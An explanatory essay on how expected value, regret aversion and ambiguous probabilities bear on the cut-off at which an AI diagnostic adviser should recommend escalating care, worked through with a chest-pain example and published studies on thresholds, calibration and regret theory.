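# Regret Aversion and Expected Value in AI Diagnostic Advice

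## Probabilities, costs and the cut-off for acting

AI systems give diagnostic advice in two settings. In hospitals, statistical models use blood results, vital signs and an electrocardiogram to estimate the probability of disease, which a doctor considers with other evidence about the patient. At home, people describe a symptom to a chatbot and ask whether it needs prompt care. In both settings, the adviser often faces diagnostic ambiguity, where the evidence does not settle whether disease is present. The adviser must then decide whether to escalate, which means recommending more urgent or intensive care, such as a test, a referral or a trip to the emergency department.

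The standard rule in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to pick the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A rival view is that an adviser should also take account of regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the action that would have been best. Regret aversion means giving large regrets more than proportional weight, and few regrets in medicine are larger than having sent home a patient who then dies. Whether an AI adviser should be regret-averse depends a good deal on what it would already recommend using expected value alone.

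### One patient

A patient arrives with chest pain. After the history, the examination and the first tests, the adviser puts the chance of a dangerous disease at 3%. If the patient has the disease and goes home, the loss is 24 units. If the patient is healthy and goes through the full work-up (scans, hours of monitoring, needle sticks), the loss is 1 unit. Correct decisions carry no loss. The numbers are invented, and any unit will do as long as both losses use it.

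| | Disease present (3%) | Disease absent (97%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 24 | 0 | 0.03 × 24 = 0.72 |
| Act | 0 | 1 | 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 |

Expected value favours waiting because its average loss is smaller. For every hundred such patients, the total loss is 97 units if all are worked up and 72 if all are sent home. Many people will find waiting uncomfortable, because three of those hundred go home with something dangerous.

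The general rule takes two lines. Write $p$ for the probability of disease, $B$ for the loss from not acting on a sick patient and $H$ for the loss from acting on a healthy one. Waiting costs $pB$ on average and acting costs $(1-p)H$, so acting is better whenever $pB > (1-p)H$. Solving for $p$ gives the cut-off probability:

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Here the cut-off is 1/25, or 4%, and the patient at 3% falls just under it. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two losses, $B/H$, so multiplying both by a thousand leaves it at 4%.

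Correct decisions are assigned a cost of zero, but a sick patient who gets treatment may still do badly. $B$ therefore measures how much worse off a sick patient is without action than with it. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through a case with a possible blood clot in the deep veins of the leg. Untreated, a patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying from it. Anticoagulant drugs cut that to 2%, so $B$ is 8 percentage points. The same drugs cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients who have no clot, so $H$ is 1 percentage point. The cut-off is therefore 1/9, or about 11%.

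Habbema then considers the case where nobody knows the ratio exactly. If it lies between 5:1 and 15:1, the cut-off lies between roughly 6% and 16%, and mortality alone gives no clear answer for patients in that range. The chest-pain patient is in the same position. If the loss from a miss is 33 rather than 24, the cut-off drops to 2.9% and the same patient should get the work-up. In borderline cases like this one, where the probability is near the cut-off, a modest disagreement about losses decides the advice.

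Such disagreements are common. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. A common recommendation is to use advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or higher, which means accepting nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. When clinicians from different countries discussed the cut-off, their choices ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% cut-off implies that a missed cancer is nineteen times as bad as an unnecessary operation, while a 40% cut-off implies that it is one and a half times as bad.

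A 4% cut-off is on the lenient side for chest pain. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* describes an analysis by Kline and colleagues that put the acceptable miss rate at 2%, the point where the risk of harm from further testing equals the chance of benefit. Read as a cut-off for a single patient, 2% implies a cost ratio of 49. A survey cited in *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* found that emergency doctors wanted an even lower miss rate, under 1% of major cardiac events. The running example uses a ratio of 24 only to illustrate the arithmetic, not as a recommendation.

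### Where the threshold approach came from

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in a 1975 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper on therapeutic decisions. They expressed it in utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit, $B$, as the utility of treating a sick patient minus the utility of leaving that patient untreated. The harm, $H$, is the utility of leaving a healthy patient untreated minus the utility of treating that patient. The resulting cut-off, $1/(1+B/H)$, is equivalent to the formula above.

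The 1975 model is deliberately simple. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list its assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient either has one illness or does not, a well-defined and effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide while the diagnosis is still uncertain. Chest pain, by contrast, has a dozen possible causes, several of them dangerous in different ways.

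Pauker and Kassirer relaxed one assumption themselves in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) by letting the doctor order a test, which splits the single cut-off in two. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test and follow the result. Suppose, for Habbema's clot patient, that an X-ray of the veins settles the diagnosis for certain but kills 0.2% of the patients who have it. The test beats doing nothing once $8\% \times p$ exceeds 0.2%, which happens at a clot probability of 2.5%, and it beats immediate treatment until that probability reaches 80%. A patient at 5%, who should go untreated if no test is available, should therefore have this one.

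That matters for AI advice because escalation very often means a test, and a cheap, safe test justifies escalating at quite low probabilities. In the running example, the work-up is the only available action, and its cost of 1 unit covers everything it involves. If a blood test costing a tenth as much could settle the question, waiting would no longer be the best choice at a probability of 3%.

### Accuracy, calibration and expected value

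People who build and judge medical AI tend to run together three goals that come apart badly in cases like this one.

Accuracy is the share of cases an adviser gets right. It treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, which puts the cut-off at 50%. Take a second chest-pain patient, with a 10% chance of disease. An adviser built for accuracy sends that patient home and is right nine times in ten. With the example's losses, though, the average loss is 2.4 units from waiting and 0.9 from acting. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point to prostate cancer screening, where a miss may end in death and a false alarm may end in treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Hardly anyone would consider those two equally bad. Yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three major 2024 machine-learning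 conferences whose 2,610 papers they reviewed using a language model. At the third, a health conference, the most common measure was how often a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

A ranking score does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would not change its ranking score, although even women at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible cut-off for advanced surgery.

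That altered model lacks calibration. An adviser is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 3% of the patients it puts at 3% turn out to have the disease. Calibration doesn't involve a cut-off, and it doesn't guarantee usefulness. *Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019) reports that American emergency departments receive more than seven million visits a year for chest pain, and that as few as 10% of these patients have an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Where the true share is 10%, an adviser that answered "10%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but would help nobody. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make the same point with a weather forecaster who predicts the long-run average every day.

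Expected value requires calibrated probabilities and a statement of the costs. This is practical because the two can come from different sources. The model supplies the probability, and patients, doctors or a health service supply the cost ratio. If the ratio changes, the cut-off moves and nobody has to retrain the model. This only works if the probabilities are well calibrated around the cut-off. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from screening for osteoarthritis, where a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm and the cut-off is therefore one third. One group of patients has a true risk of 40% and should be flagged. An overconfident model, which pushes its probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, puts their risk at 23%, so they are not flagged even though the cut-off is correct.

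Flores, Smith and colleagues observe that a model can be wrong about probabilities far from the cut-off and still support the best decisions, as long as it places patients on the correct side. For the chest-pain adviser, confusing 60% with 80% is harmless because both lead to the same advice. Reporting 3% when the truth is 5% is a serious mistake because the two lead to different advice.

### Sensitivity, specificity and triage

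Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The trade-off is between sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom a test or adviser flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears.

CoDE-ACS, a machine-learning system for suspected heart attacks, shows how the choice of cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues trained it on 10,038 patients in Scotland (*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, 2023). It combines the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with age, symptoms and other findings, and returns a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the probability of a heart attack. They then tested it on 10,286 patients from other studies, of whom 1,299 had a heart attack. If doctors act on every score of 3 or more, sensitivity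 is 97.9% and specificity, calculated from the published counts, is about 69%. With the same model and patients, acting only on scores of 61 or more raises specificity to 97.1% but lowers sensitivity to about 61%.

Lowering the bottom cut-off from 3 to 2 raises sensitivity from 97.9% to 98.8%, which means about a dozen fewer missed heart attacks in this group. But the system then clears 50% of patients at the first blood test instead of 61%, so roughly 1,100 more people stay for further checks, or about ninety for each additional heart attack caught. A hospital that makes this change is in effect treating a missed heart attack as at least ninety times as bad as keeping a patient for unnecessary checks. Doudesis and colleagues deliberately let each health system set the cut-offs to suit its own priorities.

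Van Calster and colleagues object to a popular way of avoiding the choice: picking the cut-off that gives the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This method still makes a value judgement, because it assumes that a percentage point of sensitivity is worth exactly as much as a percentage point of specificity, which is almost never true in medicine.

Much of the evidence on AI advice concerns triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Triage has more than two answers (call an ambulance, see a doctor today, see one this week, stay at home), but each boundary between neighbouring answers works like the cut-off above. Under-escalation means recommending less urgent care than the case warrants, and over-escalation means recommending more; the usual terms in triage studies are under-triage and over-triage. The urgency a case warrants depends on what is known at the time,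 so a single bad outcome cannot show under-escalation. If the patient at 3% goes home and turns out to have the disease, the outcome is terrible, but on the example's numbers the advice was still right.

### What is left for regret

Expected value already accounts for the fact that a missed catastrophe is far worse than a wasted scan, which is the most common argument for making a medical adviser cautious. The running example treats a miss as 24 times as bad as a wasted scan, so the cut-off for acting is 4% rather than the 50% that would maximise accuracy. Somebody who thinks a miss is worse than that should raise the 24, and the cut-off will fall accordingly. They should not set the loss at 24 and then also lower the cut-off to 2% because misses are terrible, since that counts the same concern twice and leaves the adviser using a ratio of 49 while its documentation gives 24.

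Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its cut-offs seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Theorists have used regret, among other things, to explain the difference. Djulbegovic and colleagues also offer another explanation. For some conditions, such as a recurrent clot, the event that defines the disease is also the event that treatment is meant to prevent, and the classic formula counts it twice. Their corrected cut-off is never higher than the classic one. Some of the behaviour that looks like regret may therefore reflect an error in the classic formula.

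That leaves two routes by which regret could change the advice for the patient at 3%. Large regrets might count for more than their size, so that one regret of 24 weighs more heavily than twenty-four regrets of 1; Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, show that the cut-off can then move, whereas regret in plain proportion leaves it where expected value put it. Or the 3% might not be a known number. Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, argues that the most a clinician can credibly offer is sometimes a range, and a range of 1% to 10% straddles the 4% cut-off, so the formula has no single probability to work with. (In online learning, a branch of machine learning, "regret" has a separate technical meaning: how much more an algorithm loses over a long run of decisions than the best fixed choice would have lost.)

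## What regret adds to expected value

Regret became part of a formal theory of choice in 1982 through two separate papers, David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* and one by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. Experimenters had found that people's choices between gambles often break the rules of expected utility, which is expected value with each outcome counted at its worth to the chooser. Bell suggested that this happens because people care about more than money, whereas the usual explanation was that the rules are too demanding for human minds. Someone who takes a safe €50 and then learns that the gamble would have paid €200 knows they chose wrongly, and might have given up a little money beforehand to avoid that. Bell thought that counting regret would make the theory better at predicting behaviour and might also make it a better guide to what people should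 choose. Its use as a guide matters more for an AI adviser, because the designers must decide what it should recommend.

Fujii and Osaki use Bell's version of the theory. If a person ends up with outcome $c$ after giving up outcome $f$, the value to that person is

$$u(c) + \lambda\, g\big(u(c) - u(f)\big)$$

Here $u$ is ordinary utility, and $g$ converts the gap between the two outcomes into regret if the forgone outcome was better, or "rejoicing" if it was worse. The weight $\lambda$ is how much the person cares about these feelings. When $\lambda = 0$, the formula reduces to expected utility.

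The theory can also be written as a direct comparison of two actions. For each possible state of the world, the chooser applies a function $Q$ to the difference in utility between the actions and weights the result by the state's probability. The chooser then adds up the results and picks the action the total favors. If $Q$ is a straight line, this is the same as expected utility. If $Q$ is convex, so that a gap twice as large counts for more than twice as much, the chooser is regret-averse.

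### Why proportional regret changes nothing

Suppose an adviser can choose among any number of actions, and the patient's true condition is $s$. Let $u(a,s)$ be the value of action $a$ in that condition and $M(s)$ the value of the best action available. The regret from $a$ is then $M(s) - u(a,s)$. Averaging over the possible conditions gives

$$E[\text{regret of } a] = E[M] - E[u(a)]$$

The term $E[M]$ is what someone with perfect foresight would get on average, and it is the same whichever action the adviser picks. The action with the smallest expected regret is therefore the one with the largest expected value.

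This step makes no difference in the chest-pain example because correct decisions there have zero loss, so each loss already equals the regret. Suppose instead that the disease causes the patient a loss of 10 units even with prompt treatment, and 34 without it.

| | Average loss | Average loss with perfect foresight | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.03 × 34 = 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Act | 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 1 = 1.27 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

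The average losses have changed, but the expected regrets are still 0.72 and 0.97, and waiting is still the better choice. The smaller figure is also the most that a perfect test would be worth for this patient, since such a test would remove all the regret.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, reached the same result from a different starting point. Decision curve analysis judges whether using a prediction model is better than treating everybody or nobody. It takes the share of patients whom the model leads doctors to treat correctly and subtracts the share treated needlessly, multiplied by $p^*/(1-p^*)$, which is 1/24 at a 4% cut-off. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin had derived the method from expected utility, and Tsalatsanis and colleagues got the same formulas from expected regret. They prefer their derivation because it is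 shorter and because they expect doctors to find it easier to state their preferences as regrets.

So a designer who promises an adviser that "minimises expected regret" has so far promised one that maximises expected value.

### When large regrets count for more than their size

Now raise each regret to a power $k$ before averaging. Waiting carries a regret of 24 with probability $p$, and acting carries a regret of 1 with probability $1-p$. Acting is better when $p \times 24^k > 1-p$, so the cut-off becomes

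$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+24^k}$$

| Power $k$ | Weight of a miss relative to a needless work-up | Cut-off | Advice at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4% | Wait |
| 1.5 | about 118 | about 0.84% | Act |
| 2 | 576 | about 0.17% | Act |

The patient at 3% is so close to the original cut-off that a power of 1.1 is enough to change the advice. For most patients, the advice changes only at a higher power. Someone with a 0.5% chance of disease is still advised to stay at home until $k$ reaches about 1.67.

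Fujii and Osaki prove a more general version. If a right treatment helps a sick patient at least as much as a wrong one harms a healthy patient, and if regret and rejoicing together grow faster than the gap that causes them, then a person who cares more about regret has a lower cut-off. In their example, someone with a cough and fever estimates a 25% chance of a severe illness such as pneumonia. They set the benefit of treatment at 0.45, the harm at 0.2 and $g$ as the cube of the gap. Without regret the cut-off is 31%, so the person stays at home. With a regret weight of 3 it falls to 20%, so the person should see a doctor. The proof also shows that the same kind of regret raises the cut-off when unnecessary treatment does more harm than necessary treatment does good.

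This caution makes ordinary outcomes worse. Of a thousand patients with a 0.5% chance of disease, five have it. An adviser with $k=2$ chooses to work everybody up, even though this causes a total loss of 995 units, compared with 120 for sending everybody home.

Telling whether a cut-off reflects regret aversion requires comparing several decisions, because a single cut-off fits more than one explanation. A cut-off of 0.17% could come from squared regrets if whoever set it considered a miss 24 times as bad as a false alarm, or from plain expected value if they considered it 576 times as bad. For a milder condition, where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, squaring turns that ratio into 9 and lowers the cut-off from 25% to 10%, a proportionally much smaller drop than the one for chest pain. Anyone who defends convex regret has to defend this pattern, in which caution grows faster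 than the stakes.

The choice also depends on whether the chooser applies regret to each patient or to a policy. Suppose a hospital must either work up or send home all of a thousand chest-pain patients, each with a 3% chance of having the disease. Working them all up turns out better only if more than 40 have it. About 30 will, and if the cases are independent, the chance of more than 40 is only about 3%. A hospital that squares its regrets would therefore send them all home, even though it would work up every one of them if it decided one patient at a time. An AI adviser that applies one setting to thousands of people looks more like the hospital choosing a rule than a doctor deciding for one patient, which weakens the case for building convex regret into it.

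### Omission, commission and acceptable regret

The medical versions of the theory, which Benjamin Djulbegovic, Iztok Hozo and Athanasios Tsalatsanis developed with various colleagues, mostly keep regret proportional. They split it into regret of omission, which follows a failure to give necessary treatment, and regret of commission, which follows unnecessary treatment. The cut-off formula stays the same, with the two regrets in place of the benefit and the harm:

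$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \text{omission regret}/\text{commission regret}}$$

A doctor who rates the first at 60 out of 100 and the second at 30 has a cut-off of one third. If the two ratings match the real losses to the patient, the equivalence proof applies and the cut-off is the same as under expected value. Otherwise, it can be higher or lower.

*Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) describes a case where regret raised the treatment cut-off a great deal. One research group had estimated that treating a patient for suspected tuberculosis does about 36 times as much good if the disease is present as harm if it is absent, which gives a cut-off of 2.7%. When the group took regret into account, the cut-off rose to between 20% and 60%. A doctor who uses a 20% cut-off counts a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary course of drugs, and one who uses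 60% counts it as less bad. Convex regret cannot explain the rise, since squaring a ratio of 36 would have pushed the cut-off below 0.1%. These doctors' regret at doing harm must have been far out of proportion to the harm itself.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, describe another way feeling can move the cut-off. Their model combines a deliberate judgement, which follows expected value, with an intuitive one, which depends on felt regret and on which outcomes are possible, regardless of their probability. In the chest-pain case, if intuition gets a fifth of the weight, omission regret is 3 units and commission regret is 1, the cut-off falls from 4% to 3%. If the two regrets are swapped, it rises to 5%.

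The model gives odd results when the stakes are very unequal. If the felt regrets equal the true losses, 24 and 1, the cut-off reaches zero once intuition has more than 8% of the weight. The doctor then works up every patient, because the intuitive part of the model gives the regret of a miss the same weight at a probability of one in a million as at 3%. That may be a fair picture of how some frightened people decide, but it would be strange to build it into an adviser whose main contribution is a calibrated probability.

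The same research group also uses acceptable regret, the loss that a decision-maker can live with if a choice proves wrong. Tsalatsanis and colleagues express it as a share of the benefit or harm at stake. Suppose a doctor would tolerate missing one necessary biopsy in twenty. The expected regret of withholding a biopsy is $pB$, and the doctor accepts up to 5% of $B$. The $B$ cancels, so this doctor is comfortable withholding whenever the probability of cancer is below 5%. Similarly, a doctor who accepts 10% of the harm of unnecessary treatment is comfortable treating only above 90%. A doctor with both limits would not be comfortable with either choice at probabilities between 5% and 90%.

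Each limit depends on only one kind of error, so acceptable regret can conflict with the cut-off. A chest-pain patient whose risk is 4.5% is above the 4% cut-off and should get the work-up, but a doctor with a 5% tolerance would be comfortable sending that patient home. Acceptable regret works better as an explanation of hesitation. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, patients would accept a possibly mistaken hospice referral only if their chance of dying within six months was above 96%, which corresponds to a tolerance of 4%. That may help explain why referrals typically come less than a week before death.

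A tolerance that suits one doctor can also be too loose for a system. In the 2010 paper's worked example, on prostate biopsies, the cut-off is 20%. At that cut-off, using a statistical model is better than biopsying nobody, but by less than 0.01, the amount of regret set as acceptable, so Tsalatsanis and colleagues conclude that the doctor can ignore the model. A missed cancer counts as 1 on their scale, so 0.01 is equivalent to one missed cancer per hundred men. A single doctor might never notice that difference, but over 100,000 men the same tolerance allows a loss equivalent to up to 1,000 missed cancers.

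### What the doctor finds out

The formulas so far assume that the chooser learns how the other option would have turned out. Bell's 1983 follow-up paper, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, considers cases where the chooser never finds out, which are common in medicine. A doctor may learn of a missed heart attack when the patient returns by ambulance or a lawyer writes, but rarely hears from a patient who went home and was fine.

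This uneven feedback can move the cut-off even if regret is strictly proportional. In the chest-pain example, if regret and rejoicing have the same weight as the losses, each sick patient contributes 72 units in favour of acting: 24 for the loss avoided, 24 for the regret avoided and 24 for rejoicing at having caught the disease. Each healthy patient contributes 3 units against acting: 1 for the loss from the work-up, 1 for regret at having ordered it and 1 for the rejoicing the doctor would have felt after a safe discharge. The ratio is still 24 to 1, so the cut-off is still 4%.

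Now suppose the doctor never hears about safe discharges and, as a simplification, feels nothing about them. The ratio becomes 72 to 2 and the cut-off drops to 2.7%, so the patient at 3% gets the work-up. If the doctor then prescribes antibiotics on suspicion, a patient who recovers without having needed them looks just like one they cured, so the doctor feels no regret about prescribing them. With that regret also removed, the ratio is 72 to 1 and the cut-off is about 1.4%.

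The cut-off shifts only because the doctor learns about different outcomes in each version. The patient is the same throughout, so it's hard to see why an adviser should copy the shift. Following up the patients who went home would give the doctor the missing information and, with proportional regret, bring the cut-off back to 4%.

### Circular choices and irrelevant options

The standard objection to convex regret is that it can make preferences circular. Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely diseases, and three drugs give the following months of relief.

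| | Disease X | Disease Y | Disease Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drug B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Drug C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Every drug gives two months on average, so they all have the same expected value. But A is better than B when regrets are squared. A patient who takes A instead of B is one month worse off under X and one month worse off under Y, so the squared regrets total 2. A patient who takes B instead of A is two months worse off under Z, which gives a squared regret of 4. By the same calculation, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

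These preferences are intransitive, meaning that the drugs cannot be ranked from best to worst. A patient who held them would pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and a third to swap C for B, ending up with the original drug and less money.

Comparing each drug with the best one available, instead of comparing drugs in pairs, prevents the cycle but creates a different problem. Suppose the pharmacy stocks only A and B, and A is the better choice, as before. It then adds drug D, which gives four months under X and nothing under Y or Z. The squared regrets, measured against the best drug for each disease, now add up to 10 for A, 8 for B and 18 for D. B is now the best choice, so adding D has reversed the choice between A and B even though nobody would take D.

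Loomes and Sugden did not accept that such preferences are irrational. They argued that taking A after rejecting B is a different experience from taking A after rejecting C, so the comparisons need not form a consistent ranking. Sugden later formalized this view in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993). His axioms for choosing between two acts resemble those from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility, but they do not require transitivity. For larger sets of options, he lets the preference between two acts depend on what else is available.

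This defence is reasonable as psychology, and experimenters have found the cycles that the theory predicts, but it is weaker as a basis for advice. A patient who asks whether to go to the emergency department or wait for the family doctor wants an answer about those two options, and would be puzzled to learn that it depended on a third that nobody recommends. Neither problem can arise when there are only two possible actions, as in the chest-pain example. Triage has more than two, so a regret-averse adviser could change its advice because somebody had added "ask a pharmacist" to the list.

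### How convex people's regret is

For a long time, much of the evidence that people are regret-averse could also be explained by event splitting, in which people give an event more weight when it is described as two smaller events. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, designed an experiment that avoids this problem and measures the shape of $Q$ directly. They tested 55 students in Barcelona and excluded one for misunderstanding the tasks.

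The researchers first built a ladder of money amounts for each student. One option paid €20 with probability one third and €16 otherwise. The other paid a larger sum with the same probability and €11 otherwise. The researchers used a series of choices to find the larger sum at which the student was indifferent between the options, which averaged about €35. They then replaced the €20 with that sum and repeated the procedure until the ladder had five steps. Because each step has to compensate for the same €5 difference between €16 and €11, the steps are equal in utility.

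The next questions measured regret. The student chose between two gambles. The first gave the fourth rung with probability three quarters, and otherwise €20. The second gave the third rung with probability three quarters, and otherwise some amount $z$. When the student was indifferent, the regret over getting €20 instead of $z$ had to weigh three times as much as the regret over missing a single step, because it was only a third as likely. If regret were proportional to the number of steps missed, $z$ would be three steps above €20. On average it was about 1.7 steps above in one set of questions and 2 in the other. Power curves fitted to the averages had exponents of 1.89 and 1.73.

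Those exponents give cut-offs of about 0.25% and 0.41% in the chest-pain formula. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, where the largest regrets were only about three or four times the smallest, compared with 24 times for the patient, and concerned sums below €100. Bleichrodt and colleagues also removed seven students from this part of the analysis because their answers contradicted regret theory, so the exponents describe people who already fitted the theory fairly well.

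Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023), in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*, repeated the measurement online with about 1,000 people. Roughly a third imagined having a rare medical condition and chose between treatments with different life expectancies, while the rest chose between sums of money. The averages again looked convex, with similar results for health and money. But most individuals violated the predictions of convex regret, and a substantial share fitted a concave curve better, which means that large regrets weighed less than their size would suggest.

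These data are noisy. Andersson and colleagues discarded more than half of the participants for misunderstanding the task or giving implausible answers, often after clicking through too fast to have read the questions. But they also cite a 2023 experiment by Loewenfeld and Zheng in which participants chose between lotteries with identical prizes and probabilities. The lotteries differed only in which prizes coincided, which matters to people who feel regret but to few others. The results went against regret theory and, if anything, pointed to concave regret.

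The difference is large enough to change a patient's care. With an exponent of 0.5, the chest-pain cut-off rises to about 17%, and a patient with a 10% chance of a dangerous disease goes home. A designer who chose $k=1.89$ because "people are regret-averse" would be applying to every patient the average of a group whose members may differ even in the direction of the effect.

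## Choosing when the probability itself is unknown

So far the chest-pain patient's chance of dangerous disease has been exactly 3%. Suppose the evidence supports only a range, from 0.5% to 6%. Decision theorists call this ambiguity or deep uncertainty. If the whole range were below the 4% cut-off, the patient should wait whatever the true figure was. But this range contains the cut-off, so waiting is better than acting only if the true figure is below 4%.

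### Where the ranges come from

An adviser usually knows things about a patient that no study has reported on. Suppose the published risk for people of this age and sex with chest pain is 3%. This patient's pain comes on with exertion, as it does for half of them, but no study gives the risk for that half separately. Their risk could be anywhere from zero, if none of the disease occurs in that half, to 6%, if all of it does. In Manski's general formula, when the average risk is $\bar p$ and a share $w$ of patients has a given feature, the risk for those patients lies between $(\bar p-(1-w))/w$ and $\bar p/w$, and also between 0 and 1. If other evidence rules out a risk below 0.5%, the patient's range narrows to 0.5% to 6%.

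Ranges like this can be too wide to be useful. Manski gives the example of American life tables, which put the average remaining life of a 50-year-old non-Hispanic white man at 29.7 years but don't separate men by blood pressure. For those with high blood pressure, about a third of the group, the tables show only that the average is between 15.6 and 42.0 years. The range narrows to between 16.3 and 25.4 years if we assume that high blood pressure shortens life and that black men live up to 2.5 years less than white men with the same blood pressure.

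Missing data have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital traces 95% of the chest-pain patients it sent home and finds that 3% of them had the disease. The untraced 5% might all have been healthy or all sick, so the rate for the whole group is between 2.85% and 7.85%. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, show that part of the worst-case error in such an estimate shrinks as more patients are traced, while the rest depends only on the share who are missing, so a study ten times larger with the same dropout rate would not reduce it.

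A decision is sometimes possible despite missing data. Manski discusses a trial of six treatments and a placebo in which some outcomes were missing. Among patients with low renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, one treatment worked in at least 66% of patients even if every missing outcome was a failure, while none of the others could have done better than 66% even if every missing outcome was a success.

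Small samples add to the doubt, since three cases among 100 similar patients are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Those patients may also have come from a different country, or from a decade when doctors used different tests.

Models that perform equally well overall can give different predictions for the same person. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained several types of model 100 times each and compared their predictions for the same 10,000 test cases. In simulated data with a cut-off of 53%, overall performance hardly varied between training runs, but individual predictions varied a good deal. When runs used the same 500 training cases and changed only the random numbers that start and order the training, the larger neural network's predictions for people with a true risk of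 40% to 50% spread over about 14 percentage points. Drawing new training cases each time increased the spread to 49 points, and two such networks put a person on opposite sides of the cut-off 40% of the time. For two simple logistic regressions, the figure was 30%. With 5,000 training cases, the network's spread fell from 14 to 9 points when the cases stayed the same and from 49 to 15 when they changed.

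The problem was milder in real data from a trial of heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The neural network's predictions again varied more than logistic regression's, but much of the variation was among patients well above the 7% cut-off, so it would not have changed their treatment. Both types of model were right about 93% of the time, the same as a model that predicted everyone would survive.

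Miller and Blume recommend the more stable model when accuracy is similar. That is sensible, but a stable model can still be wrong. Logistic regression fitted in the standard way to the same data gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is far off for patients like this one. The spread across training runs therefore shows how much the prediction depends on chance, but the true probability may lie outside it. (Other methods give sets of possible diagnoses with a guaranteed error rate.)

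### Three rules for a range

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald looked for a rule for making choices of this kind without assigning probabilities to the possible states of the world. One such rule is maximin, which picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and suggested what became known as minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

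Regret in Savage's rule is a quantity of avoidable loss, whatever anyone feels about it. For each probability in the range, it is the extra average loss from the chosen action compared with the action that would have been best had that probability been known. Waiting costs $pB$ on average and acting costs $(1-p)H$, so the difference is

$$pB-(1-p)H=(B+H)(p-p^*)$$

If the true probability is above the cut-off, this is the regret from waiting. If it is below, the regret from acting is $(B+H)(p^*-p)$. Each regret is largest at one end of the range, which runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$:

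$$\text{waiting: } (B+H)(p_U-p^*) \qquad \text{acting: } (B+H)(p^*-p_L)$$

Acting has the smaller maximum when $p_U-p^*$ is greater than $p^*-p_L$, which is the same as

$$\frac{p_L+p_U}{2}>p^*$$

The minimax-regret rule is therefore to act when the midpoint of the range is above the cut-off. Dominitz and Manski (2025) prove this in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* for a choice between surveillance and an aggressive treatment, such as surgery that completely removes a possible cancer.

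Maximin depends on total losses, including those that no treatment can prevent. Suppose, as before, that a sick patient loses 10 units with prompt treatment and 34 without it, while a healthy patient loses 1 unit from the work-up.

| | Average loss if the chance is 0.5% | Average loss if the chance is 6% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.17 | 2.04 | 0.50 |
| Act | 1.05 | 1.54 | 0.88 |

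Maximin recommends the work-up, based on worst-case values of 2.04 and 1.54. Illness leaves patients worse off under either action, so both worst cases occur at the upper end of the probability range, and maximin recommends the work-up whenever $p_U$ is above the cut-off. Minimax regret recommends waiting, which has a maximum regret of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for the work-up. Waiting has the smaller maximum regret because the midpoint of the range, 3.25%, is below the 4% cut-off.

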